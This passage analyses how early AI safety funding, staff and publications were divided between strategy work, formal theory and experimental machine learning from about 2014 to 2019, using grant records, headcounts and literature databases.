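| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Projects | 37 | 10 |
| Average award | $192,000 | $200,000 |
| Strategy projects | 8 | 2 |
| Money for strategy | about $2.3 million | $0.50 million |
| Strategy share of money | about 32% | 25% |

The 2015 strategy figure is partly an estimate. The largest award was $1.5 million for Bostrom's Strategic AI Research Centre. Farquhar listed seven smaller FLI projects as strategy, with $0.28 million of spending in 2016. He assumed that 37% of the award money was spent that year, which implies that the seven awards totaled about $0.76 million.

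The centre accounts for two-thirds of the strategy money, but it was not purely a strategy group. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as funding for "policy and technical research". If half of the centre's grant went to technical work, the strategy share of the round falls to 21%.

Counting other projects as strategy could raise the share. The Future of Life Institute also funded Peter Asaro to study who should be liable when autonomous systems cause harm, and Heather Roff to study human control over AI-driven weapons. Both are governance subjects, though not specific to advanced AI, and Farquhar's figures have no line for either. If both projects count as strategy, and each is assumed to have received the average of the awards other than Bostrom's, the share rises to about 36%. The round's total is also slightly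 uncertain, since the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives it as $6.5 million.

Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It counted six of the 37 projects (16%) as related to policy and strategy, but did not name them. After a brief review, it thought it would probably not have funded any of the six directly, and that some would have gone ahead anyway. It was more positive about 13 other projects, though it had little confidence in either judgement. It had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety without trying to solve the field's open problems. Excluding such projects would remove mostly technical work, which would raise the strategy share.

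The 2018 call focused on technical research but also allowed "other projects" that would help make AI beneficial. A $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FLI in 2017 was mainly to help run a call for technical proposals. Two of the ten winners were clearly strategy projects. Dafoe's governance programme received $276,000, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to get developers in an AI race to keep safety agreements. José Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 project on different paradigms of artificial general intelligence and their risks is harder to classify. Strategy's share of the funding is 14% if only Dafoe's award counts and 36% if all three do.

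These ranges overlap too much to show that strategy's share fell between 2015 and 2018. Without the Oxford centre, strategy received about 14% of the remaining 2015 money, less than its 25% in 2018. The 2015 call invited proposals for research centres as well as projects, and one centre award greatly raised strategy's share that year.

By a rough estimate, non-experimental work received 43% of the money in the 2018 round. Marcus Hutter's study of how to control a universal AI and James Miller's guide to utility functions (mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants) appear from their titles to be formal theory, and together they received $354,289. Adding the money for Dafoe and Han brings the total to $855,036. Some of the other technical projects may have been partly theoretical, so the true share could be higher.

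FLI's awards and Open Philanthropy's grants overlap, so adding their totals would count some money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 17% of the money for FLI's 2015 round, and that contribution is among its 20 listed grants. Muehlhauser put the contribution in the band for less than 35% strategy, which is consistent with the estimate of 32% for the whole round.

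## Counts of staff and publications

Budgets and grants show what donors and companies paid for, but the same sum pays for far more research time at a university than at an AI company. Counting researchers avoids that problem, and counting publications comes closer to measuring what the field produced. Strategy accounted for roughly a third of researchers at the main groups at the end of 2016, compared with 24% of the field's spending on technical research and strategy. Its share of publications varies much more between counts, from almost none to about half, depending mainly on which sources each count covered.

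### Researchers at the end of 2016

In his spending estimate for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Farquhar gave the size of the main technical teams at the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest, with 7 research fellows. Based on anecdotal information about hiring, he estimated that DeepMind had 3 to 4 full-time equivalents, and OpenAI and Google Brain 0.5 to 1.5 each.

Farquhar gave no such figures for strategy, but other records supply most of them. In early 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute had eight people in strategy, counting Carrick Flynn, and three in technical safety. Of those eight, only Flynn, Nick Bostrom and Miles Brundage worked mainly on AI. The other five had broader interests. Toby Ord, for example, was preparing a book on existential risk, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie was writing papers on biosecurity.

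The remaining strategy groups were tiny. AI Impacts had about one part-time researcher, and GCRI's small staff covered many risks, so together they probably had one or two people working on AI. If 10 of the 11 research members of Yale's Global Politics of AI group each spent one day a week on its work, the group would add the equivalent of two full-time people.

| Group | Technical research (FTE) | Strategy work (FTE) |
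|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 0 |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Google Brain together | 1–3 | 0 |
| FHI | 3 | 3–8 |
| AI Impacts and GCRI together | 0 | 1–2 |
| Global Politics of AI, Yale | 0 | 0–2 |
| Total | 14–17 | 4–12 |

The lowest strategy total and the highest technical total give a strategy share of 19% (4 of 21 researchers). The highest strategy total and the lowest technical total give 46% (12 of 26). The midpoints, 8 strategy researchers and 15.5 technical ones, give 34%. FHI accounts for most of this uncertainty. With the other groups at their midpoints, the share is 26% if FHI had three strategy researchers and 40% if it had eight.

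The table leaves out academics with grants from FLI. Farquhar estimates that in 2016 $1.22 million went to academic technical research and about $0.22 million to strategy projects outside the groups in the table. At $100,000 per full-time researcher, these sums would add 12 people to the technical side and 2 to strategy, which would lower the strategy share to 27%, with a range of 17% to 35%.

With the academics included, the field had about 37 researchers, of whom 27 or 28 did technical work. Later recollections are broadly consistent with this. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, and a researcher who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI at that time.

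The count is a snapshot, and it slightly overstates the technical work done during 2016 because DeepMind did most of its safety hiring late in the year. If its safety team averaged 1.5 people over the year, the strategy share, excluding academics, rises from 34% to 37%.

### Why strategy looks smaller in money

Farquhar's two budget lines for FHI in 2016 total $1.20 million, or about $109,000 for each of the institute's 11 researchers outside biosecurity. At the $300,000 he assumed for an industry researcher, the same money would have paid for four people at DeepMind. When Jan Leike moved from FHI to DeepMind, the number of researchers in the field stayed the same, but at these averages the field's technical spending rose by $300,000 and FHI's costs fell by about $109,000.

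The effect is large when money and researchers are compared across the same groups. Farquhar counted all of FHI's money as strategy. If all 11 of FHI's researchers are also counted as strategy, the groups in the table had 52% of their researchers in strategy but spent 27% of their money on it.

Industry pay explains only part of this gap. If each industry researcher had cost $109,000, strategy's share of the money would have been 35%. MIRI's spending explains more, because it spent about $250,000 per research fellow. If its fellows had also cost $109,000 each, the share would have been 49%, close to strategy's share of researchers. Strategy looks small when measured by money largely because one inexpensive institute in Oxford did most of it.

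Headcounts have the opposite weakness, since they count every researcher equally, regardless of productivity. Farquhar thought a researcher at DeepMind could conceivably be ten times more valuable than the same person elsewhere. Some of the $300,000 also paid for computing, which experiments need but essays on strategy do not. Headcounts are the better measure of how many people chose each kind of work, while spending is the better measure of the resources available for it.

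In its update for the second quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) cited Farquhar's finding that strategy work was growing slowly, then introduced a career guide by Brundage that suggested practical ways into AI policy and strategy. In the same update, FHI invited internship applications, but only from people with a machine learning background who wanted to work on technical safety.

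### Later headcounts projected backwards

A database of individual careers could in principle give the split for every year. Rice's *AI Watch* comes closest, with 7,982 entries for people's positions in and around AI safety, but 7,841 of them have no subject. Of the rest, 50 are in technical research, one is in strategy and one is in policy. These counts depend on which entries someone had labelled, so they aren't useful for estimating how the field was split.

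The database is also too broad to measure the size of the AI safety field. Rice lists 326 people at OpenAI, including board members, and counts anyone who worked at several organisations once under each, so Bostrom appears seven times. The number of positions with a known start date rises from 245 in 2014 to 823 in 2019, but much of that growth could be ordinary hiring at AI companies.

The most detailed headcount of organisations dates from September 2025. It has one list of technical organisations and another of non-technical ones, with a founding year and an estimated number of FTE for each. The compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their size from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. His charts run from 2010 to 2025, so they appear to cover the early field. Adding up the organisations that existed in each year gives these totals:

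| Year | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 56 | 49 | 47% |
| 2015 | 56 | 49 | 47% |
| 2016 | 108 | 84 | 44% |
| 2017 | 110 | 114 | 51% |
| 2018 | 134 | 182 | 58% |
| 2019 | 134 | 212 | 61% |

The compiler produced these figures by giving each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. For organisations that had closed, he used a single figure throughout. He therefore counted 30 technical safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, although Farquhar found three or four at the end of 2016. He counted 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, when its core team was under ten. He accepted that his total of about 50 technical researchers for 2015 was too high because he had assumed constant staff sizes.

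There is also an error in the other direction, because FHI appears only on the technical list, with ten people. The non-technical totals therefore omit its macrostrategy staff, who made up most of the strategy researchers working in 2016.

These estimates depend heavily on how the organisations are assumed to have grown. In an earlier 2022 version, the same compiler assumed that each technical organisation had grown steadily from nobody at its founding to its size in 2022. That method gives about 25 technical researchers for 2016, compared with 108 in the newer version. Applying it to his 2022 list of non-technical organisations as well gives a non-technical share of 28% for 2019, compared with 61% in the table. The assumed growth path produces nearly all of this difference, so neither percentage is evidence about 2019.

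The lists are more useful for the present. They include about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE in 2025, making the total 45% non-technical. The 2022 estimates were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE, or 25% non-technical. Non-technical work seems to have grown faster than technical work, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

The non-technical category also covers more than strategy work. The 2025 list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 15 at Open Philanthropy and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Leaving out organisations that mainly do advocacy, or monitor companies and support whistleblowers, lowers the non-technical share from 45% to about 41%. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI. Among technical organisations,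 a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley said it had about 18 full-time-equivalent staff, not the 10 listed, and noted that the list left out many Chinese groups.

### A database of research from 2016 to 2020

Publications are better documented than staff, but counting them requires deciding which ones count as AI safety. Two people compiled a bibliographic database to help donors assess organisations. They included a work only if it addressed the challenge of making transformative AI safe and was motivated by that challenge, so they left out papers that researchers would probably have written anyway. They also required works to be aimed at researchers, which excluded popular articles, but they did not require peer review.

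They then divided the works into technical safety and "meta safety". Technical safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems, including abstract topics such as decision theory. Meta safety covers planning, forecasting, governance, deployment strategy and policy, so it is nearly the same as strategy work. Philosophy could fall into either category. A paper about how an AI should reason in an idealised decision problem counted as technical, while one about how society should deploy AI counted as meta.

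The database is meant to cover all formal publications from 17 organisations, including FHI, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and AI Impacts. It has about 360 of these from 2016 to 2020, and about 570 other works that are older, less formal or from elsewhere. FHI was among the four largest contributors of technical work, along with CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. This is further evidence against treating all of FHI as a strategy group.

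The number of technical works depends heavily on format and affiliation.

| Technical works counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal publications from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal publications from anyone | 92 | 82 |
| Formal publications and web posts from anyone | 125 | 161 |

The first row falls by almost a third and the last rises by more than a quarter. Formal meta work from the 17 organisations did not fall in the same way, so its share of their output rose in 2020. The compilers could not explain the drop in technical work. They suggested the pandemic, slow reporting of recent papers and a shift towards blog posts as possible causes, but none of these clearly explains why only technical work fell. The drop made them doubt the data enough that they did not compare individual organisations over time.

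The rule about motivation also drew criticism. A machine learning researcher pointed out that the database included a paper with DeepMind co-authors on making image classifiers robust to corrupted images. The database left out a closely related paper that had the same lead author and four times as many citations, but no DeepMind co-author. One of the compilers replied that he would now probably exclude both, because such research would happen even if nobody were concerned about transformative AI.

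This dispute affects the strategy share because robustness and verification are large academic fields. A looser rule for inclusion would add many technical papers and few about strategy, which would lower the share, while a stricter rule would raise it.

Publication counts understate both technical research and forecasting. From late 2018 MIRI kept most of its results private by default, so the counts miss formal theory it did not publish. AI Impacts published its forecasting work mainly on its own website. The compilers counted only the featured articles there, and their analysis of formal publications excludes web content entirely.

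### Topic tags in a 2019 literature review

An annual review written for donors gives more detail on one year. Its author summarised research by organisation and gave each work a topic tag, such as forecasting, politics or decision theory. The 2019 edition has 92 tagged works, excluding one duplicate.

| Tags | Works |
|---|---|
| Machine learning safety, reinforcement learning, learning human preferences, amplification (overseeing AI by breaking hard tasks into easier ones) | 15 |
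| AI theory, agent foundations, decision theory | 10 |
| Forecasting | 13 |
| Politics | 9 |
| Strategy | 8 |
| All other tags | 37 |

The first two rows are technical research and the next three are strategy work, so strategy makes up 30 of the 55 works in those five rows, or 55%. The other 37 works include introductions, overviews, moral philosophy and research on other risks. Seven of the 30 strategy works are doubtful, because three are news items, such as the European Union's ethics guidelines, and four are mostly about other subjects, including debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Without those seven, the share is 48%.

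These figures are probably too high, because the reviewer covered strategy more fully than technical work. He summarised only the most relevant papers from CHAI, whose members produced a great deal of research. He also wrote that, as a non-expert, he found "wordy" pieces much easier to evaluate than technical ones, though he considered the technical ones much more valuable. His 25 technical works are about a third of the 73 formal publications in the database for the same year. If those 73 replace his 25, the 30 strategy works make up 29% of the total.

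That second figure may be too low, since he missed strategy work as well. The Centre for the Governance of AI listed 11 main works for 2019, more than the nine he tagged as politics across all organisations. AI Impacts told him that most of its effort that year had gone into research it had not yet published. Together, the two calculations suggest that strategy made up between a quarter and a half of publications by organisations concerned with advanced AI.

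The tags for individual organisations show how rough this count is. FHI has four strategy works, three technical ones and a paper on military attack and defence tagged "miscellaneous", which fits the mix of its staff. But none of OpenAI's four works has a technical tag, although Farquhar had classed its safety team as entirely technical. The reviewer credited each paper to the organisation that led it, so technical papers that OpenAI researchers helped write appear under other organisations. Counting works also gives a chart of conference attendance by AI Impacts the same weight as Drexler's book-length *Reframing Superintelligence*.

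Earlier editions of the review cannot show a trend because FHI, the main strategy group, asked to be left out of the 2017 edition.

### Papers at machine learning conferences

Strategy work is almost absent from a 2026 count of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). A language model screened the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019, classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and assigned each of those a topic.

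| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Training systems to be aligned | 457 | 19.6% |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 298 | 12.8% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| All other topics | 855 | 36.7% |

Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting together have 34 papers, or 1.5% of the total. The count runs to 2026, when the field was far larger than in 2019. The low share understates how many people did this work. In the 2025 headcount, 45% of the field's staff were in non-technical organisations, and they mostly published elsewhere.

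The conferences also miss most technical work from the early period. The model found only nine safety papers of any kind for 2019, while the bibliographic database has 73 technical works from safety organisations that year. Formal theory is nearly as rare as strategy, with agent foundations at 1.2%. Judging by these conferences alone would therefore make the field appear to be almost entirely machine learning research.

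The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) highlighted three publications in the first quarter of 2017. Two were on strategy and governance. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development appeared in the journal *Global Policy*, and a report on governing existential risks came out of a project for the Finnish government. The third publication, on human oversight of reinforcement learning, was the only one that could plausibly have appeared at a machine learning conference.

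## Whether counting strategy work changes the picture of a theory-heavy field

Farquhar's spending estimate for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) can be used to test whether early AI safety was theory-heavy. The estimate doesn't separate formal theory from experiments, but it lists MIRI's budget, and MIRI did mostly mathematical research. Treating MIRI's budget as formal theory and all other technical spending as experimental machine learning gives a rough approximation of the split.

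### The calculation for 2014–2017

The first three rows are in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory (MIRI) | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Experimental machine learning (all other technical research) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Strategy work | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Formal theory as a share of technical research | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
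| Formal theory as a share of technical research plus strategy | 54% | 50% | 30% | 27% |
| Non-experimental share | 100% | 79% | 54% | 54% |

In 2016, MIRI's $1.84 million was 39% of the $4.66 million for technical research. If the total also includes the $1.50 million for strategy, theory's share falls to 30% (1.84/6.16). If strategy is grouped with theory as non-experimental work, their combined share is 54% (3.34/6.16). Including strategy therefore weakens the claim that formal theorists dominated the field, but strengthens the claim that most of the field was not doing experiments.

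Counting strategy as non-experimental work makes more difference in the later years. In 2014 there was no experimental spending in this approximation, so the non-experimental share is 100% with or without strategy. By 2017, including strategy adds 17 percentage points. It also obscures a small fall in theory's share of technical research between 2016 and 2017, because the non-experimental share stayed at 54%. That share held steady because Farquhar forecast that FHI's macrostrategy budget would nearly double. With no growth in that budget, the non-experimental share for 2017 is 50%.

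The non-experimental majority in 2016 is also small. Moving $0.26 million to the experimental side would erase it, less than the $300,000 Farquhar assumed for one researcher at an AI company. Experimental work already had 46% of the money that year, compared with 30% for formal theory and 24% for strategy. The 2015 majority is much more robust, since erasing it would require moving $0.94 million, more than the whole strategy budget.

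### How well MIRI's budget stands in for formal theory

The approximation fits MIRI well for 2014 and 2015. Open Philanthropy described the research agenda MIRI had pursued since 2013 as "highly theoretical". In a Q&A on the EA Forum, MIRI said it asked how someone could achieve an outcome in principle, for instance with unlimited computing power, and worried less about whether the method was practical. In its proposal for a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, MIRI compared this approach to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight.

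The fit is less clear from May 2016, when MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning. Three researchers, half the team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. One of its eight problems was how a classifier could detect ambiguity in its training data. Suppose every training picture with a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without one shows a sunny day. The pictures don't establish whether the classifier should detect tanks or weather, so it should ask a person about a tank in sunshine. A researcher could study this by training classifiers, but MIRI wanted realistic statistical bounds, calculated before deployment, on how often such a system would make errors or ask questions. It called the project "theoretical work". In *New paper* (2016), MIRI placed the agenda between its older research and the more empirical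 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The agenda also lost staff quickly. MIRI's August 2016 plan (2016) assigned five people to it, including Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire. Both had left by the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which also announced four new full-time researchers and a shift in priorities. At the end of 2017, an annual review for donors concluded that most of MIRI's published work was still on its original subject.

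If the agenda took half of MIRI's time from May 2016, it cost about a third of that year's budget, or $0.61 million. Counting that money as experimental lowers theory's share of technical research from 39% to 26% and the non-experimental share from 54% to 44%. But by MIRI's own description, the work was about learning systems instead of idealized agents, so it may fall outside formal theory in the narrow sense, and it involved few if any experiments. In that case, theory's share still falls to 26%, but the non-experimental share stays at 54%.

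Part of MIRI's budget also paid for strategy. According to the August 2016 plan, its director, Nate Soares, intended to divide his time between technical problems and writing about strategy and forecasting. The non-experimental share includes both theory and strategy, so it is useful when the records are too vague to separate them.

#### Theory outside MIRI

Some of the academics with grants from the Future of Life Institute were theorists too. A Cambridge project studied an agent that improves its own program. The agent should accept a new version only if it can trust that version's decisions. If the new version justifies its decisions by mathematical proof, the old one must trust that the proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent system could "prove" that any action is safe. But Kurt Gödel proved that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency.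 Researchers had suggested partial theoretical solutions, and the project planned to implement them in a toy model.

In Farquhar's 2016 figures, this project, another at Cambridge on AI agents that police one another, and one at Berkeley on human oversight total only $0.05 million. Adding three larger projects that used mathematics to verify systems or to guarantee the accuracy of their reasoning brings the total to $0.25 million. It is debatable whether these three belong with formal theory, because they concerned practical systems, but they don't fit easily under experimental machine learning either.

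Other grantees proposed clearly experimental work. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA criticised formal proofs for relying on unrealistic assumptions and proposed to put growing AI systems under pressure and see whether they kept to their constraints. An Oxford team planned to test methods for inferring people's preferences on real data, allowing for human habits such as procrastination.

Theorists also worked in industry. Farquhar's notes for 2015 list one DeepMind safety researcher, apparently Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the mathematical paper on safely interruptible agents. Counting that researcher as a theorist, at $300,000 a year, raises the non-experimental share for 2015 from 79% to 88%.

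FHI poses the opposite problem. Farquhar counted all its money as strategy, but four of its ten researchers outside biosecurity did technical work. The non-experimental share falls if those four ran experiments and stays the same if they were theorists. The published work suggests a mixture, with Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike closer to theory and Owain Evans closer to machine learning.

| Assumption for 2016 | Formal theory as a share of technical research | Formal theory as a share of technical research plus strategy | Non-experimental share |
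|---|---|---|---|
| Only MIRI did formal theory | 39% | 30% | 54% |
| MIRI's machine learning agenda was experimental | 26% | 20% | 44% |
| Six academic projects were formal theory | 45% | 34% | 58% |
| One DeepMind researcher was a theorist | 46% | 35% | 59% |
| Two fifths of FHI's money paid for formal theory | 45% | 38% | 54% |
| Two fifths of FHI's money paid for experiments | 36% | 30% | 46% |

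The non-experimental share ranges from 37%, when the changes that lower it are combined, to 63%, when those that raise it are combined. The upper half of this range is more believable because the low figures assume that MIRI's agenda was experimental, which MIRI's own account contradicts. The approximation also treats every academic and company researcher as an experimenter, which is certainly wrong for some of them.

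MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives a planned 2017 budget of $2.25 million, somewhat more than Farquhar used. The higher figure raises each of the three shares for that year by one or two percentage points.

### Scenarios for 2019

Nobody has published a full breakdown for 2019, so any figure for that year depends on assumptions. The central scenario here uses budgets where they are known and guesses elsewhere.

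| Item, 2019 | Amount in the central scenario | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.0 million | reported spending |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2.0 million | reported spending |
| Ought | $1.0 million | reported spending |
| Other academic technical research | $1.0 million | guess, close to the 2017 level |
| Safety teams at AI companies | $6.0 million | guess of 20 people at $300,000 each |
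| FHI, strategy work | $2.0 million | half of one year of its main grant |
| All other strategy work except CSET | $1.5 million | reported budgets and guesses |

Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, tested whether groups of people could answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Its work was experimental, though its first subjects were people rather than learning systems. The last row covers AI Impacts, GCRI, the two Cambridge centres and the law programme at UCLA.

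The next table includes two figures for CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. The first, $11 million, is an even fifth of its first grant. The second, $3 million, is more realistic because the centre had only just begun hiring.

| Scenario for 2019 | Formal theory as a share of technical research | Non-experimental share without CSET | With CSET at $3 million | With CSET at $11 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
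| Central | 38% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Half of MIRI's work was experimental | 19% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| Companies spent $12 million | 27% | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Companies spent $3 million | 46% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Half of MIRI's work was experimental and companies spent $12 million | 14% | 25% | 33% | 48% |

The second scenario should be taken seriously because MIRI's methods were changing. In early 2017 it was recruiting software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. Later that year it told donors that it wanted to push harder on experiments (MIRI 2017). From late 2018 it kept most results private, so outsiders cannot check how the $6 million was split between theoretical work and software.

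In the central scenario, including CSET at $11 million raises the non-experimental share from 49% to 67%. If strategy is added only to the denominator, the same money lowers formal theory's share from 31% to 20%. Entering the whole $55 million commitment in 2019 would make the field 87% non-experimental and 8% formal theory, but neither figure sensibly describes what people did that year.

The non-experimental share counts CSET's briefings for security officials together with MIRI's proofs, though few people would call the briefings "theory".

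### Whether strategy belongs with theory

#### Leaving strategy out

Ngo criticised how researchers in the early field approached technical problems. Two groups could work on the same problem with very different methods. MIRI published a chart matching its topics to those in *Concrete Problems*, and both agendas included side effects. MIRI gave the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family and should not destroy neighbouring houses for materials. One researcher might look for a mathematical definition of "impact" that such a system could limit, while another might train agents in simulated environments and record the damage. A critic can reasonably ask why so many early researchers took the mathematical approach.

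The criticism that the field was theory-heavy makes little sense for strategic questions that no experiment could answer, such as how rival governments will behave. The field's technical methods are therefore better judged by formal theory's share of technical research, excluding strategy. That share fell from 100% in 2014 to 37% in the 2017 forecast.

The best reply is that people chose to work on strategy, and that choice counts in judging how empirical the field was. A donor who paid for macrostrategy in 2014 could have looked for someone to run experiments, and several interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* objected to the movement's reliance on *Superintelligence* as well as on mathematics. Some strategic questions could also be studied through measurement, as OpenAI did when it calculated the growth in computing power. But moving the money would have been hard, because FHI's philosophers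 and political scientists could not easily have become machine learning researchers and few suitable people were available to hire. The reply also does not affect Ngo's narrower complaint.

#### Counting strategy with theory

Strategy and formal theory shared donors and staff. The 2015 FLI contest that paid for Grace's work at AI Impacts also gave MIRI a grant for its mathematical research. MIRI's 2016 plan lists Stuart Armstrong of FHI among the people working on its machine learning agenda, along with Ryan Carey, who later wrote about computing trends while at FHI. Christiano helped found AI Impacts and also wrote formal theory. A newcomer in 2015 would have seen a proof about an idealized agent and an essay on how AI might take over as products of one small community that argued from first principles.

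Strategy work also often used methods similar to those of theoretical technical research. Six of GovAI's 11 main works in 2019 were conceptual. *Superintelligence* reasons about what almost any highly capable agent would want, which is close to where MIRI's research on shutdown starts.

Shared donors are a poor reason for merging the categories, though. The same FLI contest paid Oregon State University to develop learning algorithms that detect unfamiliar situations, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. If sharing donors made strategy work theoretical, those projects would be theoretical too. Shared staff are better evidence, but mainly for macrostrategy and forecasting. The governance team drew on political science and law, fields whose graduates would rarely have joined MIRI. The main remaining reason to group strategy with theory is that both use conceptual methods, which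 is true of only part of the strategy work.

#### A third category

Some strategy researchers gathered a lot of evidence without training any AI system. Grace and colleagues surveyed hundreds of machine learning researchers, and Jeffrey Ding studied Chinese policy documents. AI Impacts told the Future of Life Institute that it was estimating the brain's performance in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark for how fast a supercomputer moves through a network of connected points, to help forecast when hardware would match the brain. The Future of Humanity Institute listed strategy and technical safety as separate research areas.

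Between 18% and 45% of the works on GovAI's 2019 list were empirical. As a rough estimate, if the same share of all strategy spending in 2016 went to empirical work, that was between $0.27 million and $0.68 million. Counting this work as empirical lowers the share of the field that was neither experimental nor otherwise empirical from 54% to between 43% and 50%. The true figure is probably nearer 50%, because FHI's macrostrategy work in 2016 was more philosophical than GovAI's work in 2019.

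A critic could answer that none of this evidence was about the behaviour of AI systems. The 2016 survey measured researchers' opinions, and changing the question shifted their answers by 77 years. Calling such work empirical may make the field look better informed about its central problem than it was. That objection rightly limits what the evidence can establish, but it does not make a survey theory. Using three categories shows that formal theory had 30% of the money in 2016, strategy 24% and experiments 46%, and lets readers combine them as a particular argument requires.

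### How grouping decides the answer in a 2026 history

A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 groups strategy with theory. It covers 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including foundings, papers and grants, sorted into broad families. One family, "foundations and strategy", combines macrostrategy, forecasting, MIRI's theory of agents, and research on teaching human values to AI. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The compiler concludes that the field's main focus moved from philosophy to empirical work.

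The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. The history's narrative suggests that four of the six are the foundings of institutes that the compiler classes as macrostrategy: FHI, GCRI, CSER and the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent very bad futures. The other two seem to be MIRI's adoption of AI risk as its subject and its turn to mathematics in 2013. Separating the two kinds of work gives 44% for strategy and 22% for formal theory.

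The end of the series changes even more if governance counts as strategy. The compiler put governance in another family, with training programmes and other support for the field, and under that grouping philosophy and strategy collapse. Governance accounts for 26 of the 82 events other than grants and investments in 2024–2026, or 32%. If it is grouped with macrostrategy and forecasting instead, strategy's share falls moderately, from 44% to at least 32%, and only formal theory nearly disappears.

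The compiler warns that the event counts reflect how much someone recorded, which may differ greatly from how much happened. The records cover recent years in far more detail. Every entry before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, while later entries include papers and laws. If the 6% refers to the 82 events in the last period, the foundations and strategy family has about five events there, compared with six in the first. The records therefore show little or no decline in the family and rapid growth in everything else.

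### Cotton-Barratt's case for strategy

All these shares are calculated as if strategy and technical research competed for the same money. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that strategy can make technical research more useful. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, he said strategy includes analyzing which kinds of safety work would be plentiful and which would be scarce, so that people could direct resources better.

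Cotton-Barratt's own project for the Future of Life Institute modelled this choice. The best work depends on when human-level AI arrives and how its designers build it. If it arrives soon, researchers should work directly on safety problems in systems like those they already have. If it is distant, theory and training new researchers become more valuable, because the eventual systems may be very different. But people are "near-sighted", in that they are better at solving near-term problems, and long-term work may turn out to address the wrong thing. Cotton-Barratt planned to estimate the size of this effect partly from how well people had prepared for earlier challenges.

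A forecast can change which project is better to fund. Suppose an experimental project is worth 10 units if advanced AI comes soon and 2 if it comes late, while a theoretical project is worth 1 and 6 in those cases. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the experiments are worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 units on average and the theory 5.0. If better forecasting raises the estimate to 50%, the experiments are worth 6.0 and the theory 3.5, so a funder would move money into experiments even though the forecasting work included none.

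In 2016 the field spent $1.50 million on strategy and $4.66 million on technical research. If technical results grew in proportion to spending, strategy had to make technical research about 32% more productive to do as much good as spending the $1.50 million on technical research. The threshold is lower if extra technical money brings diminishing returns, or if strategy also helps governments and companies. By the same calculation, Cotton-Barratt's project, which cost about $0.04 million that year, needed an improvement of less than 1%.

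Evidence that strategy produced such improvements is thin. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, built a model of how money and staff turn into progress, but the Future of Life Institute reported that such models suit technical research better because its effects are easier to trace. A commenter on *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* considered strategy research important but found most write-ups of it unenlightening, and learned something from technical write-ups more often. The commenter made an exception for some early work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the work that critics of the theoretical era tend to have in mind.

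MIRI offers the clearest case of a forecast changing technical plans. By 2017, its researchers had moderately raised their estimate of the chance that AI would match human abilities before 2035. They also gave more weight to scenarios in which advanced AI resembles the machine learning of the time, and the institute began hiring engineers to test ideas. This is the mechanism Cotton-Barratt described, and it pushed the field's most theoretical group towards experiments. But the reasons MIRI listed were events such as the success of DeepMind's Go-playing program and growing investment in AI, and it did not credit research by FHI or AI Impacts.
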